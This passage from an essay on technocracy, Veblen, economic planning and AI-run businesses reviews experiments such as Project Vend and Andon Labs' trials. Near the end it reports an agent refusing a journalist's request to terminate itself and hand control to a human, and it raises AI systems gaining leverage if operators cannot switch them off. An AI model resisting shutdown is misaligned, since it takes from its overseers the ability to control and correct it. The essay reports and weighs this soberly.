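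Musk credits a different source for his vision of the future, the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks. Banks, a self-proclaimed socialist, imagined a society without scarcity or traditional jobs in which superintelligent machines play a leading part. Musk's acknowledgement is better evidence of influence than his descent from Haldeman. The novels also match his forecast more closely, because they give machines the role that the technocrats gave to human engineers.

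### The ownership objection

The main objection to the comparison is that today's AI magnates are owners and investors, the people Veblen wanted to remove from industry. Even writers who see a likeness accept the facts behind this objection. Cebalo concedes that today's technocrats do not want to replace capitalism, and Townley places Musk's businesses firmly in the free market. Tarnoff describes Musk simply as a capitalist in the podcast interview *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026).

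Veblen's definition of absentee ownership covers all corporate property, so it places Musk closer to the financiers than to the engineers, even though he helps to run his factories. Veblen's decree would have cancelled Musk's shares. When Diamandis asked Musk about his fortune, which passed 1.1 trillion dollars that month, Musk replied, "I own a percentage of companies."

Veblen's charge of sabotage fits Musk less well. Tarnoff points out that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has cut the cost of putting mass into orbit by more than 90 per cent in two decades. Slobodian and Tarnoff add that nearly all of Musk's wealth is in shares of his own companies, so he needs the public to expect rapid growth. Veblen's managers also had to satisfy investors, but did so by limiting supply.

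An owner can also withhold a service for reasons other than price. In the podcast, Slobodian says that Musk turned off Starlink, his satellite internet service, for Ukrainian forces during an attempted offensive in late 2022. Veblen expected engineers to have the power to stop a system everyone depends on, but in this case the owner had it. In Chicago Booth's *How ‘Muskism’ Is Changing American Capitalism*, the economist Luigi Zingales says, "Whoever owns the infrastructure sets the rule." Veblen reasoned in much the same way about railways and concluded that the engineers must take them over.

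The objection would still apply if AI systems replaced the managers. Sætra warns that putting AI in power in a sense also puts its makers in power, and that most of them aim to maximise profit. An AI-managed economy could therefore remain under absentee ownership even if no human executive made its daily decisions.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that technocracy is an attitude to politics, which people can hold whatever they think about property. Jańczuk summarises six traits of the "technocratic mentality" that the political scientist Robert Putnam described in 1977. Technocrats want to replace politics with technique, distrust politicians, fit poorly into democracies, think that rational analysis can resolve most conflicts, judge policies by practical rather than moral standards, and rank productivity above social justice. None of these traits concerns who owns the factories, and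 Putnam held that technocrats could be on the left or the right. Slobodian also argues that a society run like a factory floor will produce inhumane results whatever its goals. In ECPS's *Prof. Slobodian*, an interview about Muskism, he says that Musk's order rests on "a cybernetic understanding of human society", which means treating society as a system that managers steer by signals and feedback. The technocrats expressed a similar idea when they compared spent certificates to power-station meters.

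This reply works better for Scott than for Veblen, because Scott's movement had largely dropped the attack on owners. A billionaire who distrusts elected government and trusts measurement therefore shares much of what that movement cared about most. Veblen mainly distrusted business, and without the attack on ownership his proposal would have no target and no reason for a strike. If today's AI magnates have a predecessor in this history, it is Scott's movement, and they take from Veblen only what Scott kept.

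## Whether AI supplies what the engineers lacked

Neither Veblen nor the technocrats found a convincing way to decide what an economy should make. Veblen wanted accounts in physical quantities but gave no unit for them, and the technocrats' energy certificates measured only one of the things that can run short. Advocates of planning have since looked to computers, and now to AI, for a solution. Others expect AI systems to run individual firms and leave the market in place. Both ideas also raise the question of who would hold power, because Veblen's engineers had influence only while industry could not run without them.

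### The case for planning by computer

In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a socialist planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, raising the price of any good that ran short and lowering it when stocks piled up. By the 1960s, he thought computers had made this trial and error unnecessary. In economic theory, prices are the solution to a set of equations, one for each good, in which supply equals demand. In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange wrote that an electronic computer would solve these equations in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", in a passage reproduced in Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine*.

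Lange focused on computing speed, but later versions of the argument rely more on data. In 2016 Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted that the planned economy would grow over the next three decades because data would reveal the workings of the market's "invisible hand". Alibaba runs online marketplaces, so much of its data comes from people buying and selling at market prices. Ma's prediction therefore leaves open what data planners would use if those markets disappeared.

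Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that large companies already plan on the scale of a small country. Walmart's managers direct goods to its warehouses and shops, with no market between departments. Veblen had likewise pointed to chain stores as a model for distributing goods with less waste. These companies show that one organisation can coordinate an enormous flow of goods. But a retailer plans using outside prices, such as suppliers' quotes, wages and rents, and it loses money if its customers prefer another shop. A planner in charge of the whole economy would have neither outside prices nor competing shops as a guide.

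Aaron Benanav, who wrote *Automation and the Future of Work*, rejects the idea that a computer could find one best plan. He set out his alternative in two essays in *New Left Review* in 2025. *Socialism After AI*, by the writer Evgeny Morozov in The Ideas Letter, summarises and criticises them. Benanav argues that capitalism pursues only profit and that state socialism pursued only gross output. He wants ecological limits, the quality of work, free time and care to count as separate goals. Democratic "Investment Boards" would weigh these goals and decide which projects to fund. A public statistical system, the "Data Matrix", would show them the trade-offs, such as how many homes the economy could build if it also cut emissions quickly and shortened the working week.

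Benanav would use two kinds of money, one for consumption and one for investment. Nobody could trade the first kind, so it resembles the energy certificate. But he gives the public much more control than the technocrats did. Workers, consumers and community representatives would sit on the councils alongside technical experts, and firms would still compete, though not for profit.

Morozov objects that Benanav treats technology as a neutral tool to which people apply values they already hold. He argues that people are working out what they want from AI while they use it, so a board can't settle the criteria in advance. He wants many experiments instead of a single Data Matrix. A city could, for example, run open models in its schools and clinics under rules set by residents. He calls this approach "socialist baroque". Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University,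 replies in The Ideas Letter's *Automate the C-Suite* that Morozov's collectively governed systems sound much like Benanav's boards, only built from below. Morozov also says little about how his many projects would share out scarce steel or electricity, the job Veblen gave his council.

Benanav draws mainly on the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who proposed "calculation in kind", in which planners would compare physical quantities without converting them into money. Veblen's "tangible performances" were a similar idea from the same period, but neither Morozov nor Weatherby mentions Veblen, though both discuss Benanav's sources. Lange wrote his essay to answer the economists Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins. The case for AI planning grew out of a European argument about socialism, and it resembles Veblen's plan mostly because the two groups faced the same problem.

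### The calculation problem

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started that argument in 1920, a year after Veblen's essays appeared and partly in reply to Neurath. According to Dahdah's *History and Analysis of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (1987), Mises argued that under public ownership there is no market, and therefore no prices, for capital goods such as machines and factories. Without prices, planners have no rational basis for assigning these goods to one use over another. An engineer can say how much steel a bridge needs, but not whether the steel would do more good in tractors, because that depends on everything else people could make with it.

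Hayek added that the knowledge planners need is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as a half-empty lorry or a machine that needs careful handling, and the people who have it may be unable to put it into words. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine fails and tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why.

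Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela applied this argument to AI in 2023. They argue that people discover what a resource is worth by bidding for it with their own property at stake. The relevant knowledge does not exist until they trade, so a faster computer would still lack the data it needs. If they are right, Lange addressed a shortage of computing power, which was not the problem Mises and Hayek had raised.

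Defenders of planning dispute both the importance of prices and the claim that only markets can produce valuations. In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) describe prices as a telecommunications system that loses information, and they argue that computers can solve the millions of equations a plan requires. Jan Philipp Dapprich and Dan Greenwood have replied to Boettke and Candela that planners could keep a market for consumer goods and use what people buy to calculate the value of machines and materials.

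Weatherby mentions a related experiment by the behavioural economist Alex Imas, who simulated societies of AI agents and found that they did not develop money. This does not show that the agents used their resources well, though it might seem to favour Musk's forecast that money will stop mattering.

### What a computer can and cannot work out

Dapprich and Greenwood's reply depends on linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits. The mathematician George Dantzig developed the standard procedure for it in the 1940s. Weatherby, following the historian Paul Erickson and colleagues, notes that the method logically suggested that a planned economy was possible, even though Dantzig and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation opposed planning.

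An example with invented figures shows what the method adds to energy accounting. Planners have 2,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy and 100 hours of skilled labour, and they can make a product in two ways.

| Method | Energy per unit | Skilled labour per unit | Most units possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 kWh | 4 hours | 25 |
| B | 14 kWh | 1 hour | 100 |

A planner using energy accounting would choose method A because it uses less energy per unit. But method A uses up the skilled labour after 25 units, with 1,750 kWh left over, while method B makes 100 units from the same resources. The technocrats would have made this mistake because they left human effort out of their accounting, and skilled labour can be scarce even if it takes little energy.

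A linear program considers both limits at once. If a and b are the numbers of units made by each method, it looks for the largest a + b that satisfies two conditions:

- Energy: 10a + 14b ≤ 2,000
- Labour: 4a + b ≤ 100

The answer is a = 0 and b = 100. The program also calculates a value for each resource, equal to the output that a little more of it would add. One more hour of labour allows one more unit, so an hour is worth one unit. Extra energy is worth nothing because 600 kWh are already unused. At these values, making a unit by method A uses resources worth four units of output, while making it by method B uses resources worth one.

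These values work as prices, but they come from a calculation instead of a market. They also change with circumstances. If the planners had 200 hours of labour, the best plan would mix the two methods and make about 148 units. An hour would then be worth only about 0.09 of a unit, and a kilowatt-hour about 0.07. A fixed energy cost printed on each product could not have guided the planners correctly in both cases.

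Mises was therefore wrong if he meant that nobody could calculate such values without a market. Hayek's objection is stronger, because the program's plan is only as accurate as the figures it receives. Suppose the workshop that uses method B wants an easy year and reports that each unit takes two hours. The program will then plan for 50 units, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the lie. In a market, a rival who could do the job in one hour would have a reason to undercut the workshop.

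AI may narrow this gap. Hayek assumed that much local knowledge would never reach a statistician, but AI systems can now read reports, messages and camera images that no planning office could have processed. They could catch some false reports and fill in some missing ones. It is harder to see how they could record choices nobody has made, such as what a manager would give up for a machine that is not for sale.

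The program also needs someone to choose its goal. In the example it maximises the number of units because the planners chose that goal. If they made several products, they would first have to decide how much each was worth. Consumers' purchases can help them value shoes, but not railways or clean air. The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht, whom Weatherby quotes, says that "you can't optimize a trade-off". Benanav accepts this, which is why he gives the choice to elected boards and uses the Data Matrix only to inform them.

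### AI systems as managers

An AI system that manages one firm inside a market avoids much of the calculation problem because it can use prices that others have set. It still has to judge whom to believe and what to sell. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested this in a small shop at the AI company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, supplied the equipment and the physical labour.

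In the first phase, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. The shop lost money. Claudius found suppliers competently and refused orders for harmful goods, but it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave a discount code to almost anyone who argued for one.

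For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better records and search tools, and opened machines in New York and London. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but Anthropic suspected that the shop had improved in spite of Cash. Although discounts fell by about 80 per cent, refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering helped more than adding Cash did.

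Claudius also accepted false information. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive, one employee told Claudius that a whole department had backed a particular candidate. It believed this without evidence and announced that a human employee had become the actual chief executive, so the experimenters had to restore Cash. The employee was joking, but factories and regions would profit from misleading an AI planner and would try much harder to do so.

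Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. It put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a Stockholm café with human baristas. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged permits and hired staff, but took in only $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers, apparently because earlier orders had dropped out of its working memory.

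A shop in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna did no better. It started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after about five months, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One of its clerks called Luna a "decent manager" but also said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed another worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

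In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents using the strongest public models invented and ran 15 online businesses, all at a loss. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of computing. Claude made 11 of the sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but ranked first, with an average loss of $89.

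A human founder would rarely be in profit after three days either, so the trial shows little about how these businesses would have done over a year. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". This resembles what Veblen accused business men of doing, which was holding back work when it did not pay, although Astra was avoiding losses and had no market to restrict.

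Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is more optimistic than these results suggest he should be. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg 2026), he says he doubts that humans could run the original vending machine much better, and he guesses that AI could replace the people at a company like Walmart in about two years. Petersson sells a platform for AI-run businesses, so he has an interest in the forecast, and he admits that the agents do best in simple operations. The agents have made real progress since 2025, but so far they have only shown that they can run a small shop passably, not that they can do a general manager's job.

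### Whether executives are redundant

Weatherby thinks the long-run tendency matters more than such failures. He argues that modern economics and AI grew from the same post-war mathematics of optimisation, which describes a rational decision as finding the best value of some quantity. If an executive's job is to make such decisions, a machine built to optimise should eventually do it better. Earlier automation replaced manual work and left a sharp line between workers and managers. AI automates work with documents and spreadsheets, and Weatherby sees no clear line between that work and a chief executive's. He concludes that capitalism has produced machines that make its own top managers unnecessary.

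Weatherby neither proposes abolishing chief executives nor expects it to happen. He says companies are trying to keep automation from reaching their top executives. Petersson expects them to succeed, with senior executives keeping their jobs but losing most of the people under them. Project Vend offers Weatherby little support so far, because its AI chief executive was the least useful part of the system, though a weak model in a small shop is poor evidence of what later models could do.

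A more serious difficulty is that Weatherby treats executives and owners as one group, describing the managers and directors whom AI would replace as "the wealth class itself". Veblen distinguished the two. The owners of his day stayed in control because the law recognised their shares, whether or not they did any work. Weatherby imagines shareholders forcing a company to leave its chief executive's post empty, but those shareholders would still own the company and would save a large salary.

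### Who could stop the machines

Veblen's engineers could threaten to strike, but AI weakens that threat if it can do their work while they are away. Anthropic has gone further than most companies in giving work to AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. It also found that human attention limited what the agents could produce. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

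A strike at such a company would still hurt, because nobody would be there to direct the agents or check their work, but it would hurt less as the agents came to need less checking. Those who control the models, the data centres and the electricity would then be best placed to stop production. All the businesses in Andon Labs' latest trial ran on models from three companies, and each could have shut down the businesses using its models by withdrawing access. A business can protect itself by switching suppliers or running a model on its own computers, though it would still need chips and power.

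The technicians who maintain the models and data centres would be the closest successors to Veblen's engineers. They could in principle stop much of industry at once. They would need the support of other workers and the consent of the public, as his engineers did, and they would have to break with their employers.

AI systems might also gain leverage of their own if their operators could not turn them off. Lichtenberg describes a trial that Andon Labs ran with about 25 Fortune editors and reporters before a conference. One of the journalists asked the agent to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. The agent had been turning down improper requests from the journalists, so its refusal may only show that it did not take orders from customers. A refusal to obey Andon Labs, its operator, would have been far more worrying.

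Whoever can switch off an AI system usually also sets its goal. Anthropic and Andon Labs told their agents to make a profit, and the agents did not decide whether a shop was worth having. Benanav would let elected boards choose an economy's goals, but that would first require taking investment decisions away from private owners, which better AI would not do. In a company, the owners would still set the goal. If they put an AI system in charge of the half-idle plant in the earlier example and told it to maximise profit, it would make 40 units, as Veblen's business managers did.
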